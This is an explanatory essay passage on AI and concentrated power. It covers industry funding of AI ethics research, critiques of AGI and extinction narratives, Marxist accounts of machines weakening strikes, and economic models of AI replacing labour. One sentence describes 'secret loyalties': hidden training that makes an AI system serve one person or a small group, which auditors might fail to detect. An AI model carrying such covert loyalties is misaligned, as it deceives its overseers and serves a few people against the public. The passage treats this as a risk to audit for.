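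| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

A single internship twenty years ago would be enough to count someone in the 97%. Companies had directly funded the same share of AI researchers in general as of ethics authors, so there is little sign that they singled out the ethicists. The 58% is also uncertain, because another 16 ethics authors gave too little detail about direct funding. The share would be 39% if none of them had received any, and 71% if all of them had.

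Financial ties to big technology companies were also common outside computer science departments. Of the 17 opinion pieces on AI and society that Abdalla and Abdalla found in the journals Nature and Science, 10 had at least one author with such a tie. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, held several workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent job at a big technology company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

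None of these figures measures whether the money changed what anyone wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla use a comparison with the tobacco industry to show how it could. American cigarette makers set up a research council in the 1950s, and by 1986 it boasted of spending more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often controlled the money, and they rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive. They preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A funder can therefore influence a field by choosing which questions get studied, even if all the research is honest.

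The tobacco companies' motives became public through litigation in 1998. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable collection of documents about technology companies, so they don't claim that the companies intend to manipulate academics. They argue that the incentives distort research anyway, and point out that Google seems to agree when it suits the company, since it has questioned a campaign group's criticism because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

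The problem is harder for AI researchers because the owner of a closed AI model can decide who studies it and how closely, whereas a tobacco company couldn't stop a scientist from buying cigarettes and testing them. Researchers can study open-weight models without the owner's permission, but the best of these are some months behind the best closed models. Limited access also affects the newer work on power concentration. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve one person or a small group, but concedes that auditors might not get enough access to find them.

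Whittaker compares the industry's influence on research to that of the US military in earlier decades. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the argument to research on how people use computers. Corporate capture of AI research seems to differ from earlier patronage mainly in degree, since patrons have long influenced scholars and the usual remedies, public money and legal rights of access, could still work. It is still serious, because independent research is one of the checks that would reveal whether others were failing.

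### What highly cited papers value

If companies influence research, their priorities might show in the papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values they expressed, counting any property that a paper treated as desirable as a value.

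Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Autonomy, justice and respect for persons appeared in none of them. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society, and only four rigorously explained how the research would meet one. Two mentioned possible harm from the research, and one of those discussed it.

Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. Of the later papers, 79% had a tie to a company through an author or funding, compared with 81% that had a tie to a university. Links to the biggest technology companies rose from 21% to 66%, although Birhane and colleagues describe this once as a share of papers and once as a share of the companies involved.

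Custom partly explains the papers' silence about harm. Conference papers are short, and NeurIPS did not require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work until 2020, just after the sample ends. Judging a paper's values also takes interpretation. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their sentence labels, but by the usual statistical measure they agreed only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed.

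Birhane and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers define these values in ways that centralise power. This is plausible for performance, because if papers succeed by getting the best score on an enormous dataset, the researchers with the most computers will usually win. Efficiency is more ambiguous, since a method that needs less computing power might let a small university lab do more with one machine or let Google train a bigger model. The rise in company ties also doesn't show that companies caused the priorities. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis across computer science, but leaves the connection between values and funding for later work.

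### Whether talk of AGI serves the industry

The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, has since applied the argument about power to forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, argues that the promise of AGI itself helps to concentrate power. The promise keeps investors paying for ever larger computing projects, which only a few companies can build. It also gives governments an excuse to wait, or to help American companies beat China, instead of regulating the AI already in use. And it can override other priorities. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people aren't set up to solve climate change but AI might.

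AI Now similarly complains that warnings of catastrophe depict AI as all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race, which attracts money and customers to the companies the warnings are meant to restrain. The industry's history gives this some support, because two of today's leading developers grew partly out of fear of AI. OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015 said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

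But a forecast can be convenient for a company and still be true. AI Now needs separate evidence that AGI is a myth, and the evidence it gave now looks weaker. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also wrote in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and none were on the horizon. Models have since become far more capable, and businesses now spend billions on using them, which is hard to reconcile with AI having no commercial future.

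These mistakes weaken AI Now Institute's argument about power less than they weaken its forecasts, because the argument doesn't depend on AI working well. The institute says the industry's plans would disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". It argues that employers get the benefits of AI at work, while software that monitors staff and sets their tasks makes their jobs less secure and less safe. The dependence argument, by contrast, holds only if AI works extremely well, because a company can't do without its staff until machines can replace them.

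Both arguments apply to wage negotiations. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses that AI will soon do their jobs. If the nurses believe it, they may lose some leverage and settle for less, even if the software later turns out to be useless. AI Now complains that stories about AGI treat workers as collateral damage when they should be helping to decide how their work changes.

### Who had the ideas first

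In the January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues cite none of the scholars discussed above, including Kalluri, Crawford, Whittaker, and Mohamed and his co-authors. They do not cite Zuboff either. They do cite political scientists, economists and a 2021 paper by Leggett on corporate capitalism and superintelligence. That paper appeared in the same conference proceedings as the study by Abdalla and Abdalla, so the two literatures sometimes shared a venue.

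The 80,000 Hours profile has a similar gap. Its reading list covers AI-enabled coups, the "intelligence curse" and lock-in, but includes no work by these scholars. The profile acknowledges that many people in government, law and universities work on concentrated power in general, but its count of a few dozen people includes only those working on the extreme kind. Leaving out the AI Now Institute makes sense if the subject is a small group permanently taking control of everything, but not if the subject is AI companies that nobody can hold to account.

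Missing citations show that safety researchers overlooked relevant work, but not that anyone borrowed ideas, since people can reach similar conclusions independently. 80,000 Hours worries about "epistemic interference", in which powerful people prevent others from understanding what is happening, and calls it the least studied of its three routes to extreme power concentration. Whittaker had already described one form of it in 2021, using examples from real companies and universities. Kulveit and colleagues say that arguments like theirs could apply to research, but concentrate on the economy, culture and the state. The scholarship on corporate capture would have supplied much of the missing analysis of research.

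AI ethics scholars had also described the concentration of data and computing power, the inability of ordinary people to contest automated decisions, and the use of international rivalry to justify helping large companies. They have a good claim to priority on all of this, although some of these ideas were already old when they wrote about them.

AI ethics scholars have a much weaker claim to the idea that AI could free the powerful from depending on human labour, though some people close to the field came near it. In 2019 Fei-Fei Li, formerly chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, co-wrote a Stanford proposal for $120 billion of government investment. VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power* quotes the proposal's warning that badly managed AI could bring power to an elite few and "poverty, powerlessness, and a lost sense of purpose" to most of the world. But the proposal attributes powerlessness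 to unequal sharing of the gains, and it doesn't explain why people without jobs would be unable to demand a better share.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest predecessors on labour were economists, including Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom they credit. In 2018, Korinek and Stiglitz considered whether AI might replace workers so thoroughly that people could no longer afford necessities and would be too weak to protect their property rights.

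Many AI ethics scholars reject the premise. Crawford emphasises how much human work AI requires, from mining to labelling data. If AI will always need that work, the people who do it have potential leverage, and the dependence argument fails. They may still have little leverage in practice, because a company can replace one data labeller with another, as Mohseni's model of competing suppliers would predict. But the hidden labour in today's systems doesn't prove that later systems will need it. If they don't, a theory of power based on the exploitation of workers won't explain what happens to workers who are no longer needed.

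### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some of the same scholars say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already does. Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who put money into AI companies. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw highlights Whittaker's contrast between the marginalised people AI harms now and the powerful people it might harm later. A 2023 Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

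Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the accusation as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

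Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already had influence in many industries and usually play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The researchers concede that the two concerns may sometimes compete. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

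One of the paper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting anyone's motives. The paper's weakest claim is that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment. How OpenAI and Anthropic began gives reason to doubt this. The paper also uses "existential risk" to mean extinction, so it doesn't settle whether warnings about permanent disempowerment distract from today's inequality and surveillance.

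Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

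This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people worry less about other problems, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't give the same money to two projects, and a minister has limited time for AI. An experiment with headlines also can't detect the effect that AI Now alleges, in which warnings persuade investors and governments to support the largest companies. Researchers would need to follow budgets, staff and legislation over several years to test that.

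Campaigners may have a different reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine themselves in such a scenario. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about mental health, relationships and job losses, the last of which matters most to the question of leverage.

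## Machines and workers' power in Marxist and labour process theory

A machine can weaken workers' bargaining power before it replaces any of them, because an employer who could install it has less to fear from a strike. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described employers who bought machines to protect themselves against strikes. His account is the starting point of labour process theory, the study of how owners use technology and management to control work. Marxists have had more than 150 years to ask what happens when owners need fewer workers, so the claim that these AI risks are old political problems renamed is especially plausible here.

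### Machines against strikes

Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". One of his examples is James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer. After long strikes by engineering workers in 1851, Nasmyth brought in machine tools that mostly ran themselves and that a boy could watch over. He told a commission on trade unions that he had cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

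The strikers' advantage had been their skill. A skilled craft worker keeps some independence from the employer because he or she "cannot be replaced overnight", as Kautsky wrote in *The Economic Doctrines of Karl Marx*. Marx wrote that once a machine can do the skilled part of the work, the worker becomes unsaleable, like paper money the government has withdrawn.

Workers displaced by machines look for jobs elsewhere, joining what Marx called the industrial reserve army of the unemployed. In his theory, this army is useful to capital because competition for jobs holds down the wages of people in work, and because employers can hire from it quickly when business picks up. Blake, in *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, describes it as a condition of capitalism's existence.

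Marx accepted that machines also create jobs. Spinning machines made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers earned more, and people crowded into weaving until the power loom ruined 800,000 of them. His figures for the British cotton industry are more mixed than his conclusions. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of workers fell from about 452,000 to 401,000 while the number of spindles rose, so spindles per worker increased from 67 to 80. But the industry had employed only 379,000 people in 1857, and the American Civil War disrupted its cotton supply during the 1860s.

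### The worker as watchman

Marx went further in *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. He imagined a factory in which the worker "steps to the side of the production process" and becomes its "watchman and regulator". The machine has the skill. Society's accumulated knowledge, which Marx called the general intellect, is built into equipment that capital owns. Wealth then depends more on science than on hours of work. Capital keeps reducing the labour it needs but still measures wealth in labour time, and Marx expected this contradiction to destroy the system's foundations. Workers could then take over the surplus and share the time saved.

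Later Marxists put great weight on the general intellect, although *Marx against Marx* argues that the text is mainly about fixed capital, meaning machinery and other lasting equipment. The step from automation to liberation is difficult because Marx didn't explain how people whom production hardly needed would make the owners hand it over. Workers who watch over the machines might manage it, since someone who minds a hundred machines can stop more production than someone who works one. If the machines could also monitor themselves, nobody in the factory could stop them.

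### Deskilling and consent

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, revived this line of research with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In what is known as the deskilling thesis, he argued that managers break skilled work into simple tasks, both to pay less for it and to control it.

He took the argument about pay from the computing pioneer Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes eight hours, of which two need a craftsman who earns £20 an hour and six need only a labourer who earns £10. The job costs £160 if the craftsman does all of it. If the employer divides it between the two, it costs £100, and the craftsman is needed for only a quarter of the time.

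The argument about control came from the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to plan every worker's day in writing. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, lists the three principles that Braverman found in Taylor's system. Managers collect the workers' knowledge and turn it into rules, so that production no longer depends on craft skill. They separate planning from doing. They use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step. AI developers have applied something like the first principle on an enormous scale by training models on text and code that working people wrote for other purposes.

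Braverman said little about what workers think of all this, and Michael Burawoy tried to fill the gap. He spent ten months in the 1970s as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, and in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why workers work as hard as they do. The operators earned extra for beating a target, and they made this a game called "making out". They tried to reach up to 140% of the target but no more, in case management raised the target. The game made dull work bearable, and anyone who played it had accepted the rules. Burawoy concluded that management needs workers' consent as well as coercion.

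Consent can make it easier for people to give up control. *Who Should Own the Robots?*, a July 2026 essay by Paolo Natali in The New Republic, describes an experienced software engineer who now thinks of himself as an "AI manager". He instructs one AI agent to write code and another to test it, then reviews the result. Natali was struck that the engineer seemed proud of this new role, although it had made years of skill less valuable. An employer still needs the engineer's cooperation, but doesn't have to turn work into a game to get the agents to cooperate.

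### How managers automated the machine shop

The best-known case in labour process theory is the historian David Noble's study of metal-cutting machine tools, *Forces of Production* (1984). A skilled machinist used to read a drawing of a part, decide how to make it and guide the cutter.

1. After the Second World War, General Electric and others developed a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the tape could then repeat them.
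2. John Parsons, who manufactured helicopter rotor blades, pursued a different idea that became numerical control. A programmer in an office turned the drawing into numbers, and a tape of those numbers guided the tool. Engineers at MIT developed it with money from the US Air Force and demonstrated it in 1952.
3. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that were hard to cut by hand, and it bought the new machines for its contractors. Managers also liked a system that moved planning from the shop floor to the office. General Electric dropped record-playback, although Noble thought it would have suited a lot of ordinary work.
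4. On the shop floor the tapes contained mistakes, tools wore down and pieces of metal varied. Somebody who understood cutting had to notice and step in, so companies that put cheap, untrained operators on the machines risked ruined parts. Machinists could also slow production by turning down a dial that overrode the programmed speed.
5. In 1968 General Electric began an experiment at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, in which machinists organised more of the work themselves. Management later ended it, and Noble argued that it had come to threaten managers' control.

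Noble had good evidence that managers wanted control, but it is harder to know how much this mattered, because the Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. Machinists' loss of control wasn't permanent, because later computer-controlled machines allowed them to write and correct programs on the shop floor.

Record-playback is a precedent for AI because it also copied workers' skill. But a tape could only reproduce the part the machinist had made, so the company needed a machinist again for each new part. A model trained on many examples can do work that nobody has recorded. Numerical control also left machinists some leverage because the program never quite matched conditions at the machine. A system that could detect a worn tool and adjust the cut would remove that leverage too.

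### Where workers' power comes from

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two kinds of worker power in a 2000 article. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economy, and associational power comes from organisations such as unions and parties. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided structural power into marketplace power and workplace power. Marketplace power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or another way to make a living, while workplace power comes from being able to disrupt production by stopping a small but essential part of it.

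A technology can weaken one kind of workers' power and strengthen another. The assembly line made craft skills less important, but it connected thousands of jobs, so a few workers could stop everyone else's work. In the winter of 1936–37, workers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, halted most of the company's production and won recognition for their union.

| Form of automation | Power it weakens | Power it can create |
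|---|---|---|
| Machines that replace a craft skill | Marketplace power of skilled workers and their craft unions | Marketplace power of machine builders, programmers and repairers |
| Assembly lines | Marketplace power of craft workers | Workplace power of anyone who can stop the line |
| Software that manages workers | Associational power, if workers rarely meet or the software exposes organisers | A shared grievance among everyone under the same system |
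| AI that does most of a job | Marketplace and workplace power of people in that job | Power of the remaining specialists, and of workers who supply chips and electricity |
| Full automation | All structural power, which leaves unions without an effective strike | None based on work |

Silver also followed the car industry around the world. When workers in one country became strong, companies automated or moved production somewhere cheaper, and new labour movements grew in the new locations, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. The Italian Marxist Mario Tronti, whom Pasquinelli quotes, had argued in 1964 that workers' struggles come first and capitalist development responds to them. On either account, employers escape one group of workers by coming to depend on another. An employer who replaces workers with AI might depend on a much smaller group, such as the staff of a chip factory,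 or eventually on none.

### Managing with software and bargaining over AI

Algorithmic management means using software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, monitoring staff or judging their performance. It continues Taylor's programme with better instruments. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 managers. Of the firms surveyed, 90% in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include fairly simple software, so they don't mean that algorithms run most workplaces. Many of the managers had concerns, including that it was unclear who was accountable for a decision and that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic.

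A company manages workers closely because it still needs them, so algorithmic management is better evidence of tighter control than of exclusion. But it can also make it harder for workers to act together. Delivery riders who take orders from an app may never meet, and the company may control the only way to reach them all. The European Union's law on platform work requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another. It also requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, so it is too early to know how well they work.

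Dockworkers have exceptional workplace power because so much trade passes through a few ports, and American dockworkers recently used it to bargain over automation. In October 2024 they closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment.

A company with a copy of a video game performer's voice might use it to keep recording during a strike. Video game performers struck for more than ten months before suspending the strike in June 2025. Under the contract they ratified the next month, companies need a performer's consent to use a digital replica, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This helps only while the company wants that particular voice. If an artificial voice that copies nobody is good enough, suspending consent won't stop the company from using it.

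Natali is more pessimistic about office workers. In The New Republic he argues that AI eliminates their roles before they can come to see themselves as a class, so they can't form unions. He notes that the first union at a major American technology company was certified only in 2022. Organised workers can bargain over AI, as the performers did, but the performers' union was already decades old. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) likewise argues that workers will need well-funded organisations that can take part in decisions made by companies and governments.

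### Exploited or excluded

In Marx's theory, capitalists exploit workers by keeping part of what the workers produce. Capitalists want that part to be as large as possible, but they need workers to get it. People whom AI disempowers may have the opposite problem, because nobody wants their work.

Wright had already analysed this difference in *Class Counts* (1997). He pointed out that European settlers in North America wanted the land but not the labour of the people who lived there, so they had an economic interest in driving them out or killing them. Employers, by contrast, would be ruined if their workers disappeared, which gives workers some power and makes employers seek their consent. Carvalho's comparison of AI's worst outcome to colonialism therefore has a close Marxist precedent.

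A worker can pass from one condition to the other as machines get cheaper. Suppose she produces £100 of goods a day and is paid £60, which leaves her employer £40. If a machine could do the same work for £80 a day, a strike would cost him only £20 a day, because he could use the machine and still keep £20. If the machine's daily cost fell to £50, he could cut her wage to £50 and keep the other £50. She would then be more exploited than before, even though he hadn't installed the machine. If the cost fell to £10, he wouldn't agree to pay her a wage she could live on, and threatening to strike would gain her nothing.

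The reserve army of unemployed people holds down wages only while employers might hire from it. If machines did everything for less than it costs to keep a person alive, there would be no wages to hold down. Marx knew that individual workers could lose everything, and he wrote about some who starved after machines displaced them. But in his theory capital still needs workers somewhere, which is where it differs from the dependence argument.

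### Profit without workers

Full automation is also a problem for Marx's explanation of profit. He held that only living labour creates surplus value, the value workers add beyond their wages, which their employer keeps. A machine only gradually transfers its own value to the goods it helps make.

Marx's example of a carpet factory can show what follows. The owner begins with 100 workers at £30 a year each and £3,000 of raw materials. He then replaces half the workers with £1,500 of machinery. Assume that each worker creates surplus value equal to his wages, and suppose that the owner later replaces the remaining workers with another £1,500 of machinery:

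100 workers: £3,000 surplus ÷ £6,000 capital = 50% profit

50 workers: £1,500 surplus ÷ £6,000 capital = 25% profit

No workers: £0 surplus ÷ £6,000 capital = 0% profit

If the 50 workers each created twice as much surplus value, profit would return to 50%, but no such increase can restore profit when there are no workers. In Marx's theory, a single automated factory could still make money by capturing surplus value that workers create in other businesses, but a fully automated economy would have no surplus value to capture. Most economists reject the theory and think that an owner can profit from a scarce machine whether or not anyone works on it.

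Marxists have defended the claim that only labour creates value in different ways. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), an essay in a socialist magazine, defends it on the grounds that AI lacks causal powers unique to humans. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that this misreads Marx, who didn't explain value by people's special creativity. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* argues that profit still depends on workers even as competition pushes companies to replace them.

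Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff took the possibility that machines will replace workers more seriously in *Inhuman Power* (2019). Khreiche (2020) explains that they disagreed both with left-wing critics who play AI down by pointing to the human labour behind it and with optimists who expect automation to lead beyond capitalism. They thought the industry was aiming for a level of automation that would give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". Bozkurt (2023) adds that they rejected the view that capital will always need human labour, which is common among followers of the Italian tradition to which Tronti belonged.

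In answer to the problem of value, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence might one day match the human ability to learn, imagine and turn to almost any task, which Marx thought made human labour special. Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* sets out the further conditions an AI system would have to meet to create value as a worker does. It would have to be legally free to sell its labour, because a system that a company simply owned would still be equipment. It would also have to need wages, perhaps to buy electricity and computing power. Capitalism could then continue without people, with machines as its working class.

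This saves Marx's theory only by imagining an economy in which machines earn wages. Companies would have little reason to create such an economy if they could own the machines outright. It also matters less for who holds power than for the theory. A group whose machines made its food, its weapons and more machines wouldn't need profit in Marx's sense. Capitalism might end, as Marx predicted in the *Fragment*, but the same people could still be in charge.

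The book, which appeared six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, does show that safety researchers weren't the first to think of AI as an escape from dependence on workers. In a 2021 article in the Marxist journal New Proposals, Sam Popowich quotes the book's phrase for one version of this future, "capital's emancipation from the human", which the book associates with the philosopher Nick Land. But the book also poses a problem for the renaming critique, because Dyer-Witheford and colleagues were describing a possible break with the history of capitalism, in which capital had always needed workers.

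Many socialists still doubt that the break is coming. Como (2026), in *AI, data and inequality*, emphasises the human labour behind AI, as Crawford does. But *Inhuman Power*, quoted by Khreiche, warns that data cleaners and data scientists "may both be working themselves out of a job". Como expects ordinary people to share in AI's benefits only through class struggle, as with earlier technologies. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues want collective ownership of AI and not just a basic income, while Natali would make displaced workers part-owners of the machines that replaced them. If workers wait until the machines have replaced them, they will have to win that ownership without being able to strike.

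## Whether the economy would stop needing human labour

A strike costs a taxi company little if its cars drive themselves. Economists call a self-driving car a substitute for the driver, because it does the same job, and an ordinary car a complement, because it earns nothing without a driver. According to the dependence argument, AI will turn most of the economy's capital into a substitute for labour. Economists have modelled in some detail how that would affect wages, but their models also show that wages are a poor measure of workers' leverage.

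### Higher wages with less leverage

Economists often describe a whole economy with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (including AI), L is labour, and a is the weight given to capital. r determines how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can produce some output without workers; otherwise it produces none.

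Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, so output is 1. If employers pay workers what an extra worker would add to output, labour gets 60% of the total, which is about the long-run share in the United States. Capital then grows to 100 units while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, r is 1/2, and:

With workers: Y = (0.4 × √100 + 0.6 × √1)² = 4.6² = 21.16

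Without workers: Y = (0.4 × √100)² = 4² = 16

The results depend heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Labour share after the growth | Wage compared with the start | Output lost without workers, at the start | Output lost without workers, after the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.7 times | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.6 times | 84% | 24% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5% | unchanged | 60% | 1.5% |

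With an elasticity of 2, workers end up far richer but much less able to bring the economy to a halt. If they all walked out, the owners would still have 16 times what the whole economy used to produce. The owners would also no longer pay wages, so their income would fall by only 13%, compared with 60% at the start. The workers' labour would still be valuable, because the output lost without it has grown from 0.84 units to 5.16.

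With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and labour, capital is nearly useless without people. Labour gets almost all the income and is still needed however many machines the owners buy.

The formula assumes that workers are interchangeable and that they all stop work at the same time. No union could organise such a stoppage, but a few workers at a chokepoint could do damage far out of proportion to their numbers. The formula also holds the elasticity fixed, although better AI might raise it.

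### When machines can do most tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models machines gradually taking over human work. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one adds little without more of the others.

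Suppose there are four units of capital for each unit of labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. In Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage is 1 when machines can't do any of the tasks. It rises to 2.56 when machines can do half of them, because people can concentrate on the other half. It falls back to 1 when machines can do 80%. At that point, so many workers are competing for the remaining tasks that some go back to doing what machines do, and employers pay a person no more than a machine that does the same work would cost.

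Now suppose that machines can do 90% of the tasks. If everyone stopped working, output would fall to zero, because nobody would do the other 10%. If half of them stopped, output would fall by only 10%, because the other half could do all the tasks that machines can't. Workers would have complete leverage if they could all act together, and very little otherwise. Even so, their wages would have fallen, whereas in the economy with an elasticity of 2, wages rose as leverage fell.

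Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

1. In business as usual, automation continues at a steady pace and some tasks always remain for people. Wages rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts output growth in this scenario at about 2% a year.
2. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
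3. In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same thing happens within five years. Korinek and Suh took the range of 5 to 20 years from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.
4. In the last scenario, AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly, such as office work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

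Wages could therefore collapse even if machines can't do everything, and they could later recover. The results depend mainly on how many very hard tasks there are, which Korinek and Suh assume rather than measure.

### An economy that would not miss its workers

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers where an economy might end up if AI could do all useful work given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food and national security. Live performance, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

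Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside some people, and may leave some supplementary work to humans. Computing power and human labour would then contribute to output separately, much as in the last row of the table. Nobody could earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If $40 of computing power can do an hour of an engineer's work, she can earn at most $40 an hour, however much the economy grows.

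Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so an efficient economy must be getting at least that much from them. Labour's share of income, though, would shrink towards zero. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working in the AGI world, "we would not be missed", whereas the economy would collapse if that happened today.

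The economy could take a long time to stop needing human labour. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as a brain has, the supply would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match humanity, which is 16 to 23 doublings. People's labour could remain valuable for years after AI was able to do every job, because there would be too few computers to replace everyone. If AI needs much less computing power than a brain for the same work, that period would be shorter.

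Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing unless governments stop it. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, but Trammell and Patel argue that he could be right about a future in which AI and robots do the work. Their argument depends on that assumption, as the table shows. With an elasticity of 0.5, owners who accumulate a hundred times as much capital see their share of income fall from 40% to less than 1%. With an elasticity of 2, their share rises to 87%, so large fortunes keep growing faster than wages.

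Differences between owners would grow too. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and two families start with equal fortunes. One reinvests everything it earns and the other spends half. After 50 years, the first family is about ten times as rich as the second. A family that started with only wages might never catch up. Davidson's point that people would still receive all the income may be true but not very reassuring, because the income could go to fewer and fewer of them. This also assumes that owners keep their property, that heirs don't squander it and that governments don't tax most of it away.

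### Reasons the economy might still need people

If some essential tasks stay too hard for machines, the economy will still need people who can do them. Restrepo assumes that no such tasks will remain. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are enough of them, but they point out that the human brain has limited computing capacity, which suggests that machines could eventually do everything people can. Even if such tasks remain, they might not protect most workers. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, they find that automation can leave an ever smaller group of superstars with rising wages, while most people's work loses much of its value.

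People may also prefer that other people do some things for them. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch.

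Even if people keep paying for human service, the workers providing it may not gain much leverage. A strike by singers would disappoint audiences but wouldn't interrupt essential services such as electricity. Fortune (2026) summarised Restrepo's argument as saying that most work isn't important enough to bother automating. If so, people might keep their jobs but have little power to bargain by striking, because owners who wouldn't bother to replace a worker may not mind much if she stops working. Judges and lawmakers are different, since their decisions bind other people whether or not their work adds to output.

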